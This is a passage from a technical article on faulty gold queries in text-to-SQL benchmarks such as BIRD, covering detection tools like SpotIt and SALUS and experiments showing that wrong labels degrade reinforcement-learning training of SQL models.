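In total, 63 of the 90 gold queries (70%) were flawed. The paper's abstract seems to rely on this figure when it claims that over two-thirds of apparent generator failures come from flawed labels, but the sample doesn't support that claim. The team sampled only gold queries that the check had rejected, whether or not the system's query had matched them. This excluded failures where the check had accepted the gold query, in which the system is more likely to be at fault.

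The 70% is also too high as an estimate for all the rejected gold queries, because half of the sample comes from the smaller group, where nearly every gold query was flawed. Weighting the groups by size gives about 674 flawed queries out of 1,067, or 63%, with a 99% confidence interval from 34% to 85%. The paper's percentages imply that the 63 flawed gold queries in the sample consisted of 42 that were wrong, 19 whose questions were ambiguous, and 2 that returned columns nobody had asked for.

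The most useful result is that when the check rejected the gold query but accepted a different one, the judges found the gold query flawed or disputed in 43 of 45 cases (96%). A gold query in this group is almost certainly flawed or disputed, so a benchmark's maintainers could start with the group's 358 examples and waste very little time. The judges knew that the check had rejected every query they were reading, which may have made them a little too ready to agree, but this is very unlikely to explain such a high rate.

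For BIRD, the team estimates 349 flawed gold queries, about 23% of the development set. That count excludes any that the check accepted. Even after allowing for benchmark errors, Alrashed and colleagues estimate that the check accepts about 41% of wrong queries. If it accepts flawed gold queries at the same rate, BIRD has nearly 600 of them (39%), close to the 34% that the PhD students found by reading.

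### Searching for a database that separates two queries

SpotIt, which Klopfenstein and colleagues released in October 2025, searches for a database on which the gold query and a system's query return different results. It does this without a language model.

No program can compare two queries on every possible database, so SpotIt limits the number of rows. Bounded equivalence checking means testing whether two queries agree on every database with at most K rows in each table. Klopfenstein and colleagues explain it with two queries on a table R:

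```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1

SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2
```

Suppose K is 1, so the table has at most one row. The program treats the id in that row as an unknown number, x. The first query returns the row if x > 1, and the second returns it if x > 2. The results differ when exactly one of these conditions is true:

$$(x > 1 \;\text{and}\; x \le 2) \quad\text{or}\quad (x \le 1 \;\text{and}\; x > 2)$$

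The program gives this formula to a solver, which looks for values that make it true. The only whole number that works is 2, so the two queries return different results on a table with a single row whose id is 2. If no number had worked, the queries would return the same result on every one-row table, and the program would try again with two rows.

SpotIt limits its search to five rows. In a test on one system, raising the limit from one row to two exposed many more differences, but raising it above three added few. SpotIt also runs both queries on each database it finds, to confirm that the results differ.

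One of the faults it exposed is in a BIRD question about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain antibody. The codes "-" and "+-" both stand for normal levels, so the query should exclude both. The gold query has this condition:

```sql
WHERE rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

SQLite reads it as two separate conditions joined by OR, although it looks like "neither of these values". The second condition is a piece of text, which SQLite treats as false, so only "-" is excluded. SpotIt found a database with a single patient, whose level is "+-". The gold query returns this patient's date of birth, while the system's query correctly returns nothing. On BIRD's own data both queries return 28 August 1989, so ordinary scoring could not have exposed the difference.

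### Which of the two queries is wrong?

Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten systems on BIRD's development set, checking only the queries that had been scored as correct. If every query that SpotIt could distinguish from the gold query were scored as wrong instead, the systems' scores would fall by 10 to 14 percentage points. A version of CSC-SQL would drop from first place to fourth.

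Such a score would be fairer only if the gold queries were right. The team read a random sample of 50 CSC-SQL queries that SpotIt had separated from the gold queries, to find the main reason for each difference. They also read all 36 questions where SpotIt had separated the gold query from all ten systems' queries.

| Main reason for the difference | 50 queries from CSC-SQL | 36 questions where all ten systems differed |
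|---|---|---|
| Problem with the gold query | 32 | 31 |
| Ambiguous question | 5 | 3 |
| System's query is wrong | 13 | 2 |

Most of the lost points would therefore punish a system for an annotator's mistake.

SpotIt can't tell these cases apart, because it takes two queries and a schema as input but not the question. Swapping the two queries would produce the same separating database. Someone has to read the question and decide what the answer on that database should be. This is usually quick because the database has so few rows, but it doesn't settle an ambiguous question. One BIRD question asks how many male patients with Behçet's disease had tests in certain years and did not stay in hospital. One query counts examinations and the other counts patients, and the researchers consider both defensible.

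An earlier tool, SQLDriller, automates this decision. As *SALUS* describes it, SQLDriller builds databases that separate several candidate queries and has a language model answer the question on each database. It flags the gold query if another candidate matches more of the model's answers. On the 298 hand-checked BIRD examples, SQLDriller reached an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.84 for SAR-Agent.

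SpotIt mostly exposes different faults from those that lower systems' scores. Its search began with systems' queries whose results had matched the gold result on BIRD's data, so the faulty gold queries it found had not caused false negatives for those systems. These gold queries are still worth fixing, because they could cause false negatives if the maintainers updated the data.

Some separating databases are also unrealistic. In the antibody example, the patient was born on 1 January 1000. In SpotIt+, a newer version of the tool, Klopfenstein and colleagues first infer constraints on the data, so the search is more likely to find differences that matter in practice.

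How many queries the method can handle also depends on the SQL they use. SpotIt could handle 94% to 97% of the BIRD queries it was given, but only 51% to 61% of the queries for a set of Spider 2.0 questions, many of which need functions that it doesn't support.

### Agreement among several models

The 36 questions suggest a shortcut, which is to have people check a gold query when good systems all disagree with it and perhaps skip it when they all agree. *NL2SQLBench* (Hou, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source systems on BIRD and also found inaccurate gold queries. It recommends that people review any query that runs but fails the automatic scoring, since such cases often turn out to be annotation errors.

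Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL*, used agreement among models to clean BIRD's whole development set. Wrong gold queries were distorting their comparison of models that write SQL with models that write Python. Three models (Qwen3-238B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max) checked the 1,534 gold queries, and 1,193 passed because the models agreed. Experts reviewed the other 341 without seeing each other's verdicts, and they corrected 259 and confirmed 82.

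This method found errors efficiently, since three-quarters of the queries the experts read needed correcting. But nobody read the other 1,193, so a wrong gold query among them passes if all three models repeat the annotator's mistake, such as a forgotten DISTINCT.

How likely is it that several models make the same mistake? *SALUS* gives a calculation for four models that are each right 65% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is

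$$(1 - 0.65)^4 \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5%, and the chance that they also agree on the same wrong answer is smaller still.

The models' errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because one misleading column description, like that of rtype, can cause the same error in all four. BIRD's public gold queries may also have been in the models' training data. In Hu and colleagues' test, two of the three models belong to the same Qwen family, so they probably make more of the same errors than unrelated models would. Agreement among repeated answers from one model is even weaker evidence. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found that a model can be highly consistent and still be wrong.

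*SALUS* measured how well model agreement identifies wrong gold queries, using the 200 random examples with 68 known errors. A majority vote flagged a gold query if more than half of the four models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) disagreed with it. The counts below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Method | Gold queries flagged | Correct flags | Errors missed |
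|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 66 | 51 | 17 |
| Majority of the four models | 85 | 60 | 8 |
| SALUS | 77 | 62 | 6 |

SALUS, the full system, improves on the vote by adding 44 simple tests, such as whether a "how many" question has a query with COUNT. It also estimates, without human labels, how reliable each model is for each kind of query. On the larger set of 298 examples, it caught 127 of 134 plain SQL errors but only 4 of 7 errors caused by inconsistent data. All the models query the same inconsistent data, so their results are less likely to differ from the gold query's.

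The majority vote passed 115 of the 200 gold queries, and eight of those (7%) were wrong. At that rate, about 80 of the 1,193 queries Hu and colleagues approved would be wrong. The real number is probably higher, because their test was more lenient: it passed 78% of the gold queries, while the majority vote passed 58%. If 34% of the development set is faulty, about 520 examples have errors, twice as many as the experts corrected, though Hu and colleagues may have defined errors more narrowly.

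The remaining errors could also bias later comparisons. Hu and colleagues later tested DeepSeek-R1 on the cleaned set, which the model had helped approve. Any mistake that DeepSeek-R1 shared with the annotators could have passed the check, and the model would then be marked correct for repeating it.

### Rules drawn from the schema

Some faults are visible in the query and the schema alone, without a language model or a second query. The most important is a join that multiplies rows, which can inflate sums as well as counts. Here is an invented shop database:

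| orders: id | total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 |

| items: order_id | product |
|---|---|
| 1 | Lamp |
| 1 | Desk |
| 2 | Chair |

The two orders are worth 140 together. This query is meant to add them up:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.total)
FROM orders JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.id
```

The join repeats order 1 for each of its two products, so the query adds 100 + 100 + 40 and returns 240.

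A program can detect this risk from the schema alone. The schema declares orders.id as a primary key, so no two orders share an id. It doesn't declare items.order_id unique, so one order can match several items. Any sum of a column from the orders table after this join may therefore count some orders more than once. The same reasoning reveals this risk in the district join in BIRD's financial database.

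*sqlsure* is a tool that applies such rules. According to its page on Socket, it catches faults such as double counting after joins, wrong join columns and sums of averages. The developer reports no false alarms on 2,568 gold queries, the combined size of the Spider and BIRD development sets.

However, the tool raised only 45 flags, on fewer than 2% of the queries. At the error rates that people found in random samples (about 25% for Spider and 34% for BIRD), the two sets would contain nearly 800 faulty examples, so the rules find roughly one in 17. A rule with no access to the question can safely flag only what would be wrong for almost any question, so it cannot detect a missing condition or a wrong year. The Leeds query without DISTINCT, for example, would be correct if the question asked for the number of concerts.

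## Training against wrong gold queries: the 600-example experiment

A wrong gold query can mislead a model during training as well as lower its test score. Zhu and Kang (2026) measured the harm to training in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They corrected a sample of 600 examples from BIRD's training set and trained five models on both the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

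### Learning from an execution reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at a task. A program checks each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. In text-to-SQL, the usual check is the comparison used to measure execution accuracy. A query gets a reward of 1 if it returns the gold result and 0 if it doesn't. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names two systems that use this reward alone, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 and SQL-R1. Other developers add smaller rewards, such as one for a partly correct result.

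This kind of training needs only the right answers, not worked solutions. Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, trained SQLCoder-7B on 2,961 questions about athletes and tournaments without showing it any gold queries. The share of test questions it answered correctly rose from 31% to 50%. They assume that if the answer is correct, so is the code. However, a wrong query can return the right answer by coincidence, and the assumption doesn't help if the answer in the dataset is itself wrong.

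Most of these systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of queries for the same question, and GRPO calculates an advantage for each one by comparing its reward with the rewards of the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

G is the number of attempts, r is the reward for an attempt, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write that query again, and a negative one makes it less likely. The effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

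### Rewarding the annotator's mistake

The annotator forgot DISTINCT in the gold query for the question about stadiums in Leeds. If a model makes 16 attempts at this question, of which 12 are correct and 4 also leave out DISTINCT, only the 4 wrong attempts earn a reward against that gold query. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Against a corrected gold query, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is the same.

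| | Advantage with the wrong gold query | Advantage with the right gold query |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 12 correct attempts | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 | (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58 |
| Each of the 4 attempts without DISTINCT | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 | (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73 |

The wrong gold query reverses the sign of every advantage. Each mistake's advantage is also three times as large as the penalty on each correct attempt, because GRPO gives successes larger advantages when they are rare. As training continues, the mistakes become more common. Once they make up 12 of the 16 attempts, each remaining correct attempt gets an advantage of −1.73. If all 16 attempts leave out DISTINCT, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing more from this question.

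The advantages are also zero if all 16 attempts are correct and the gold query is wrong, since every attempt then earns 0. The model learns nothing, but it doesn't get worse either. The same is true if 12 attempts are correct and the other 4 make mistakes that the annotator didn't make. In that case, though, a correct gold query would have taught the model to avoid those mistakes.

So a wrong gold query misleads the model only if the model sometimes makes the same mistake as the annotator. Otherwise, the wrong query just wastes the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) makes this point about RLVR in general. In text-to-SQL, wrong gold queries probably mislead the model often, since language models make some of the same mistakes as annotators, including faulty joins like the one by district.

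### The experiment

Zhu and Kang, who also worked on the audit of BIRD Mini-Dev, drew their 600 examples at random from BIRD Train. One researcher proposed each correction and a second checked it, and they repeated this until it passed. Another researcher settled the two disagreements. The researchers corrected 372 examples (62%).

They then trained five open-weight models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B) on each version. A model could run a query, look at the result and revise the query before giving its final answer. It went through the training set ten times and made 16 attempts at each question on each pass, for a total of about 96,000 attempts. The reward was 1 for a match with the gold result, 0 for a mismatch and −1 for failing to mark a final answer. All other settings were the same for every model and both versions of the data.

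Zhu and Kang tested the models on Arcwise's version of Mini-Dev, which corrects 161 of the 498 examples. The uncorrected set would have favoured models that had learned the annotators' mistakes.

All five models did better when trained on the corrected examples than when trained on the originals, by 5.7% to 12.1%. These appear to be percentage points, which would be between 28 and 60 of the 498 test questions. Because the comparison is between two trained versions of each model, the gap doesn't mean that training on the original examples made any model worse than it was before training.

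### Why PGFC didn't help

Correcting 600 examples by hand is slow, so an algorithm that tolerates the faults would help. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed one, policy gradient with forward correction (PGFC), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Zhu and Kang used PGFC to train the same five models on the original 600 examples. These models were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on the corrected examples with ordinary GRPO. On the faulty data, PGFC did not consistently improve on GRPO, and it did significantly worse with GPT-OSS-120B.

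PGFC replaces the advantage with a weight that depends on ρ, the share of correct attempts that the checking program wrongly rejects. An accepted attempt gets a weight of ρ, and a rejected one gets ρ − 1. Zhu and Kang set ρ to 0.62, so the weights were +0.62 and −0.38. Suppose that the program rejects each correct attempt with a probability of 62%, regardless of the question and of what happens to the other attempts. The average weight of a correct attempt is then

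$$0.38 \times 0.62 + 0.62 \times (-0.38) = 0$$

As long as the program rejects wrong attempts more often than correct ones, the wrong attempts have a negative average weight. Training therefore shifts probability from wrong answers to correct ones.

This reasoning suits a program that makes scattered mistakes, such as a maths checker that sometimes fails to match 12/36 with 1/3. But a wrong gold query rejects all the correct attempts at its question, not 62% of them, and a right gold query may accept all the correct attempts at the next question. In the stadium example, PGFC gives each of the 12 correct attempts −0.38 and each of the 4 mistakes +0.62. The signs are the same as under GRPO, and no value of ρ between 0 and 1 would change them.

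The weights of correct attempts may still average out to about zero over the whole training set, but the model can respond differently to different questions. It can therefore learn the annotator's mistake on questions where the gold query is wrong, while still learning the right query on the others. If annotators made the same mistake on many questions, the model can learn to make it in general.

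PGFC can also do harm when all 16 attempts are correct and the gold query is wrong. It gives each attempt a weight of −0.38, which discourages correct queries, while GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and so does no harm. This might explain the poor result with GPT-OSS-120B.

Another possible explanation is that the PGFC runs were in effect ordinary GRPO. PGFC's weight is the reward minus a constant. Cai and colleagues warn that if a program subtracts the group's mean from these weights and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with rewards, the correction cancels out and ordinary GRPO is left. Zhu and Kang's settings for their maths experiments list GRPO's advantage for every algorithm, including PGFC. If they did the same for SQL, the PGFC and GRPO runs on the original data differ only by chance. The chance differences would then be large, since PGFC trailed GRPO by at least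 4.2 points on one model (its largest gap was 16.3, and GRPO's was 12.1).

The value of 0.62 is also questionable because it is the share of examples with a fault, whereas PGFC needs the share of correct attempts that the checking program rejects. In the re-scoring of the BIRD leaderboard, 48 of the 100 examples had faults, but only about a third of the answers that CHESS got right on the corrected data had been marked wrong before. The true ρ for the training examples is therefore probably well below 0.62. A better estimate wouldn't have made the method work, though, because the signs would still have been wrong.

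Cai and colleagues knew their assumption was a simplification. They also tested PGFC on errors that depended on the format of an answer, and it still helped. In that test, the program decided separately for each distinct answer text whether to reverse the reward, so two correct solutions to the same problem could get opposite verdicts. A wrong gold query, however, gives all correct attempts the same wrong verdict. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the correction leaves a bias when errors depend on features of the answer, and they suggest also improving the checker in such cases.

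### Can RLVR tolerate wrong labels?

Two papers from 2025 suggest that faulty training data does surprisingly little harm. Both tested models on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for answers that matched an incorrect label. Its score rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 with correct labels and 21.4 with random rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed all the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Their Qwen model reached 72%, compared with 76% when they reversed none. They argue that a wrong answer often contains sound reasoning, and that RLVR mostly brings out abilities the model already has.

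Zhu and Kang reply that many of the supposedly incorrect labels in *Spurious Rewards* were correct. They checked 20 and found that 8 were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. Using GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the labels. A model trained on the rest scored 9 points lower than one trained on correct labels, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With half of the labels wrong, five modified algorithms, including PGFC, scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO on clean data.

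This is a good answer to the result with incorrect labels, but it can't explain the gain from random rewards, which don't depend on labels. That gain is still a poor argument for tolerating bad data. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards mostly failed with Llama and OLMo models. In a February 2026 revision, they attribute the gain from random rewards to a side effect of GRPO, which can amplify habits a model already has. They warn that such gains need not reflect real improvement in the model's abilities.

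Zhu and Kang disagree with Lv and colleagues, arguing that randomly reversed rewards are a poor model of a fixed checker with wrong answers in its key. A reversed reward favours every wrong answer to a question equally, so it doesn't consistently reinforce any particular mistake. A wrong gold query does reinforce a particular mistake, and annotators with the same habit repeat that mistake in the gold queries for other questions, where it is rewarded again.

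*Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), helps to explain why random reversals do so little damage. They show mathematically that RLVR moves a model in the right direction as long as the checker accepts a larger share of correct attempts than of wrong ones. Errors mainly slow learning above this threshold, but below it wrong answers come to dominate. Experiments on programming tasks with random errors confirmed the threshold. When Lv and colleagues reversed 40% of the rewards, the checker still accepted 60% of correct attempts and 40% of wrong ones. Training collapsed when they reversed 50%, which makes the two shares equal.

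In the stadium example, the checker rejects every correct attempt and accepts every wrong one, so it falls far below the threshold. A dataset can be above the threshold on average and still contain many such questions. For text-to-SQL, the average is therefore less informative than the number of mistakes that annotators and models share.

The best evidence against Zhu and Kang comes from a later experiment that used consistent errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. In most settings, accuracy stayed close to normal with up to 30% wrong labels. Beyond that, the results depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models tolerated 70% in maths and science, but on graph problems both Qwen's and Llama's accuracy fell at 50%. Zhu and Kang had found a small loss of 1.5 points with only 10%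 wrong labels. BIRD Train, where they found faults in 62% of examples, may well be in the range where the damage depends on the model, although not every fault produces a wrong gold result.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies and concluded that the two sides had mostly studied different things. They write that random errors mainly slow learning, while wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes gradually lower its accuracy. The only remedy they found for the second kind was to check the labels again. They also warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. This criticism applies to Zhu and Kang's maths experiments but hardly to their SQL experiment, where three of the five models came from other developers.

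### How strong is the evidence from SQL?

The test set is large enough that gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose a model has two versions, one trained on the original examples and one on the corrected examples, and exactly one of them is right on 100 of the 498 test questions. Chance would give either version a lead of 20 or more questions only about one time in 20, and the smallest gap was about 28 questions.

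Training results also vary by chance, because the model's attempts are partly random and each update depends on them. Zhu and Kang report no repeat runs for SQL, so the gap for any one model could be several points too large or too small. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, because all five models did better with the corrected data. If the corrections made no difference, this would happen by luck about one time in 32. The same runs don't reliably show whether one model is more sensitive to faulty data than another.

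The 600 examples are about 6% of BIRD Train, and all five models learned from the same ones. A sample of this size is enough to estimate the share of faulty examples to within about four percentage points, but it doesn't show whether the gap would shrink with more data. Training with 2,500 corrected examples gives further evidence on that question. A file name in the paper's appendix suggests that the corrected version may have contained only 588 examples. A difference of 12 examples is unlikely to explain the gap, and it would have put the corrected version at a slight disadvantage.

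It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from misleading gold queries and how much from wasted questions. Only 228 of the original examples had no fault. If a model trained on only those 228 did as well as one trained on all 600 corrected examples, developers could delete faulty examples instead of repairing them, which would be much less work. If the model trained on the 228 did no better than one trained on the original 600, the faulty examples would seem to have done little active harm.

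The length of training may have widened the gap. Zhu and Kang stopped after ten passes, when the training rewards had levelled off. They didn't look at test scores, to avoid tuning the models to the test. But a reward from faulty data can keep rising while the model gets worse. In their maths experiment, the model trained only on wrong labels peaked about a third of the way through training and then declined. If the same happened with SQL, a developer with a small set of reliable test questions could stop earlier and lose less performance.

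The corrected training and test data may also share conventions. Anyone correcting a disputed gold query has to choose, for example, whether to return one tied row or all of them. If Zhu and Kang usually made the same choices as Arcwise, their corrected examples taught the models the test's conventions, and part of the gap reflects that agreement rather than better SQL. The two teams worked separately, which reduces this risk. However, two members of Zhu and Kang's team reviewed Arcwise's corrections and judged them valid, so the teams evidently have similar ideas of a correct query.

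Other features of the test set favour the models trained on the original data. Arcwise left 337 of the 498 examples unchanged, and these still reflect the habits of BIRD's annotators. The audit of Mini-Dev found faults in 102 of them, so about a fifth of the test set was still faulty by the standards of Zhu and Kang's own group. On those questions, a model that had learned the annotators' mistakes could earn points by repeating them, which would make the measured gap too small. Separate scores for the 161 corrected questions and the 337 unchanged ones would help show which of the two biases is larger.

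## BIRD-Platinum: correcting 2,500 training examples

The 600-example experiment left open whether the harm from wrong gold queries would shrink with more training data, and whether training on them could make a model worse than it was before. The same Illinois group studied both questions using BIRD-Platinum, a corrected sample of about 2,500 examples from BIRD Train. Zhu, Jin, Choi and Kang describe it in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, which they released in March 2026 and have since revised. The open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 became more accurate after training on the corrected sample, but less accurate after training on the original BIRD Train, which has almost four times as many examples.

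### Five stages of checking

Every example went through the same process:

1. The AI reviewer from the audit of Mini-Dev looked for faults and suggested corrections.
2. An SQL expert corrected the question, the evidence and the gold query. The expert could use the AI report as a hint but also had to look for faults it didn't mention.
3. A second expert corrected the original example without reading the first expert's version, and ran the AI reviewer on that version. The second expert then compared the two corrections and the new report. If they conflicted, or if the report pointed out a real error, the example went back for another correction.
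4. If the first expert disputed the rejection, three experts voted.
5. The finished example went through automatic tests.

The second expert rejected 16.2% of the first corrections, and some examples needed four rounds. Only five examples went to a vote.

Unlike BIRD's original annotators, who trusted the evidence they received, these experts worked from a checklist that covers the evidence too:

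| Part | What the experts checked |
|---|---|
| Question | The database can answer it. It has only one reading and makes clear what to return, including whether to remove duplicates. The answer isn't empty, and every condition narrows the result. |
| Evidence | It is relevant and agrees with the question. |
| Gold query | It returns exactly the required columns and handles ties, duplicates and missing values. It uses the right tables, applies every condition and calculates totals or averages over the right groups. Any rule for extracting text works on the whole database, not just on a few sample rows. |

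Some of these checks are specific to training. If a question's correct gold query returns no rows, any other query that returns no rows would also earn the reward. The experts changed the conditions in such questions until the gold query returned a result.

BIRD-Platinum also records how to compare results. A request for "any two papers" by an author has many right answers, so the comparison program accepts any two from the full list. When a question asks for a top five in order, the program compares the results row by row, because BIRD's usual comparison ignores order.

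Zhu and colleagues preferred missing a fault to introducing a new one, and they don't claim to have found them all.

### How many examples needed correcting

| Fault | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Wrong gold query | 52.1% |
| Faulty question | 26.2% |
| Wrong evidence | 18.2% |
| Unanswerable, so discarded | 1.5% |
| At least one of these | 61.1% |

One discarded question asks how many suppliers are in the United States, but the database has no locations for suppliers.

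Because the sample is large and random, the error rate for all of BIRD Train, judged by the same standard, should be within about two points of 61.1%. That would be close to 5,800 faulty examples. The earlier sample of 600 gave almost the same rate (62%), but the same group judged both samples.

The AI reviewer had a precision of 90.6% but found only 24.5% of the errors that the experts identified. If it missed faulty examples at the same rate, relying on it alone would have left about 46% of the examples faulty.

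For *Know Your Context Bank*, Li, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) at Google had two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, review 6,980 examples from BIRD Train. The main check removed an example only if both models agreed that the query didn't do what its question asked. Of the 1,821 reviewed questions that are also in BIRD-Platinum, the team removed 343. Zhu and colleagues had corrected the gold query for 317 of those 343 (92.4%), compared with 45.6% of all 1,821, so the two groups largely agree on the clearest errors.

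Zhu and colleagues had corrected about 830 gold queries among the shared questions, and the Google team removed only 38% of those examples. The two models may have missed some real errors. They were also told to ignore choices of style, so some of the corrected queries that the team kept were probably disputed rather than plainly wrong.

Two rougher checks also suggest that BIRD Train contains faulty gold queries. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge 2,258 BIRD Train queries that involve two or three tables, and only 45.4% were approved. Approval required confidence, so some of the others were probably right. *LearNAT* (2025) reports that 425 of BIRD Train's 9,428 gold queries (4.5%) don't run at all.

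### A wrong threshold and a missing weight

One question says "over 1000 likes", but the annotator coded the condition as more than 10. Suppose three posts have 5, 40 and 1,500 likes. If the question asks how many have over 1,000, the right answer is 1, but the faulty condition gives 2.

A model is unlikely to turn 1,000 into 10 by itself, so in training all its attempts would probably fail and it would learn nothing from the question. If the evidence contains the same error as the reference query, however, a model can earn the reward by following the evidence instead of the question. For example, one question asks about directors of "at least 10 movies", but its evidence gives the condition as more than 10, which leaves out anyone who directed exactly ten.

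The second example asks for the range of basketball players' body-mass index, which is weight divided by height squared, times 703 when the units are pounds and inches. The original gold query amounts to this:

```sql
SELECT MIN(weight * 703.0 / (height * height)),
       MAX(weight * 703.0 / (height * height))
FROM players
```

Here are three invented players, one of whose weights is missing and recorded as 0:

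| Player | Weight | Height | Body-mass index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 200 | 78 | 23.1 |
| Brook | 250 | 82 | 26.1 |
| Cole | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The original query returns a range from 0 to 26.1. The corrected query keeps only players with a known weight and height, and returns 23.1 to 26.1. (A missing height recorded as 0 would do no damage, because SQLite returns an empty value when it divides by zero, and MIN and MAX skip empty values.)

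This fault is more dangerous in training than the one about likes, because a model can easily fail to handle missing values too. Ties and duplicates are similar, and the team lists them with missing values as the three main kinds of hidden error in the gold queries.

### Training on the original and corrected data

Zhu and colleagues trained on 85% of BIRD-Platinum and used the other 15% as a validation set to choose which checkpoint to test. The model made 16 attempts at each question and could query the database for up to five turns. They trained it with CISPO, a variant of GRPO with the same advantage formula.

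Kimi-K2.6 was tested on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev, each with 498 questions. Arcwise-Plat-Full corrects the questions, evidence and gold queries, while Arcwise-Plat-SQL corrects only the gold queries.

Training on BIRD Train lowered Kimi-K2.6's accuracy on the two test sets by 7.0 and 5.0 points, while training on BIRD-Platinum raised it by 7.2 and 5.0 points. On average, the two trained versions differed by about 12 points, or 60 questions. Training on wrong gold queries can therefore make an already strong model less accurate, and using more faulty examples does not make up for their errors.

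They ran the same comparison with Qwen3-235B, a model from another company, and added two parts of Spider 2.0:

| Test set | Questions | Lead of the model trained on BIRD-Platinum over the one trained on BIRD Train |
|---|---|---|
| Arcwise-Plat-Full | 498 | 11 points |
| Arcwise-Plat-SQL | 498 | 16 points |
| Spider 2.0, SQLite questions | 135 | 12 points |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 547 | 14 points |

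An earlier version of the paper reported smaller leads on the first two test sets, 8.2 and 9.0 points, and almost the same lead on Spider 2.0-Snow. The size of the effect seems to depend on details of the training run, but training on the corrected data gave better results every time.

The earlier version also reports Qwen3-235B's reward and test accuracy during training. Reward rose on both datasets, but test accuracy rose when the model was trained on the corrected data and fell when it was trained on BIRD Train.

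Faulty validation questions can harm results as much as faulty training questions. Qwen3-235B scored highest on the original BIRD validation questions after 30 training steps, but the version saved then scored only 77.3% on Arcwise-Plat-Full, compared with 85.9% for the version saved after 290 steps, which scored highest on the corrected validation questions. A developer who can't correct a whole training set could still correct a few hundred validation questions.

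In 30 problems that needed DISTINCT, a model trained on uncorrected data used it correctly in only five. This is the mistake from the Leeds stadium example. Models sometimes forget DISTINCT even without that training, so the faulty data may not have caused all 25 failures, but training on BIRD's gold queries would reinforce this kind of mistake.

### Rewards for coincidental matches

Correct gold queries don't make every reward correct, because a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence. Thinking Machines, whose training service the team used, gives the example of a question about the average amount a customer spends on book orders. The correct query totals each order and then averages the totals, while a wrong query averages the prices of the items. For a single order of two books at $10 and $20, the correct query returns $30 and the wrong one returns $15. In BIRD's data, each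 of this customer's orders has only one item, so both queries return the same number.

The team used VeriEQL, which works much like SpotIt, to detect such cases. In a pilot run, 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the gold query. Two queries can count as non-equivalent even if their results differ only on a database that would never occur in practice, so Thinking Machines goes too far in concluding that the reward reinforced a wrong query nearly one time in three.

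The team then changed the reward in two ways. A query that matches the gold result but fails VeriEQL's test gets 0.8 instead of 1. The model loses 0.1 if it fails to write out what each evidence note requires, and another 0.1 if it doesn't check its final query against the notes. The team added these penalties because 24.2% of failures in a pilot analysis came from ignoring the evidence. For instance, one note defined "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model wrote a condition for less than 5.

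| Kimi-K2.6 after training on BIRD-Platinum | Accuracy on Arcwise-Plat-SQL |
|---|---|
| Plain reward | 88.55% |
| Modified reward | 91.37% |
| Modified reward, most common result of 16 attempts | 92.97% |

The last score matches the 92.96% that BIRD reports for people. The modified reward adds only 14 correct answers, a much smaller effect than the choice of training set.

The modified reward complicates the comparison on Kimi-K2.6, however, because the team used it for the run on BIRD Train but not for the run that gained 7.2 and 5.0 points. The modification helped with corrected data, but it can hurt training when the gold query is wrong. Suppose the annotator forgot DISTINCT, but the data contains no duplicates. Under the plain reward, queries with and without DISTINCT both get 1, so the model learns nothing from the difference. Under the modified reward, VeriEQL finds that the correct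 query, with DISTINCT, is not equivalent to the gold query, so it gets 0.8 while the incorrect query without DISTINCT gets 1.

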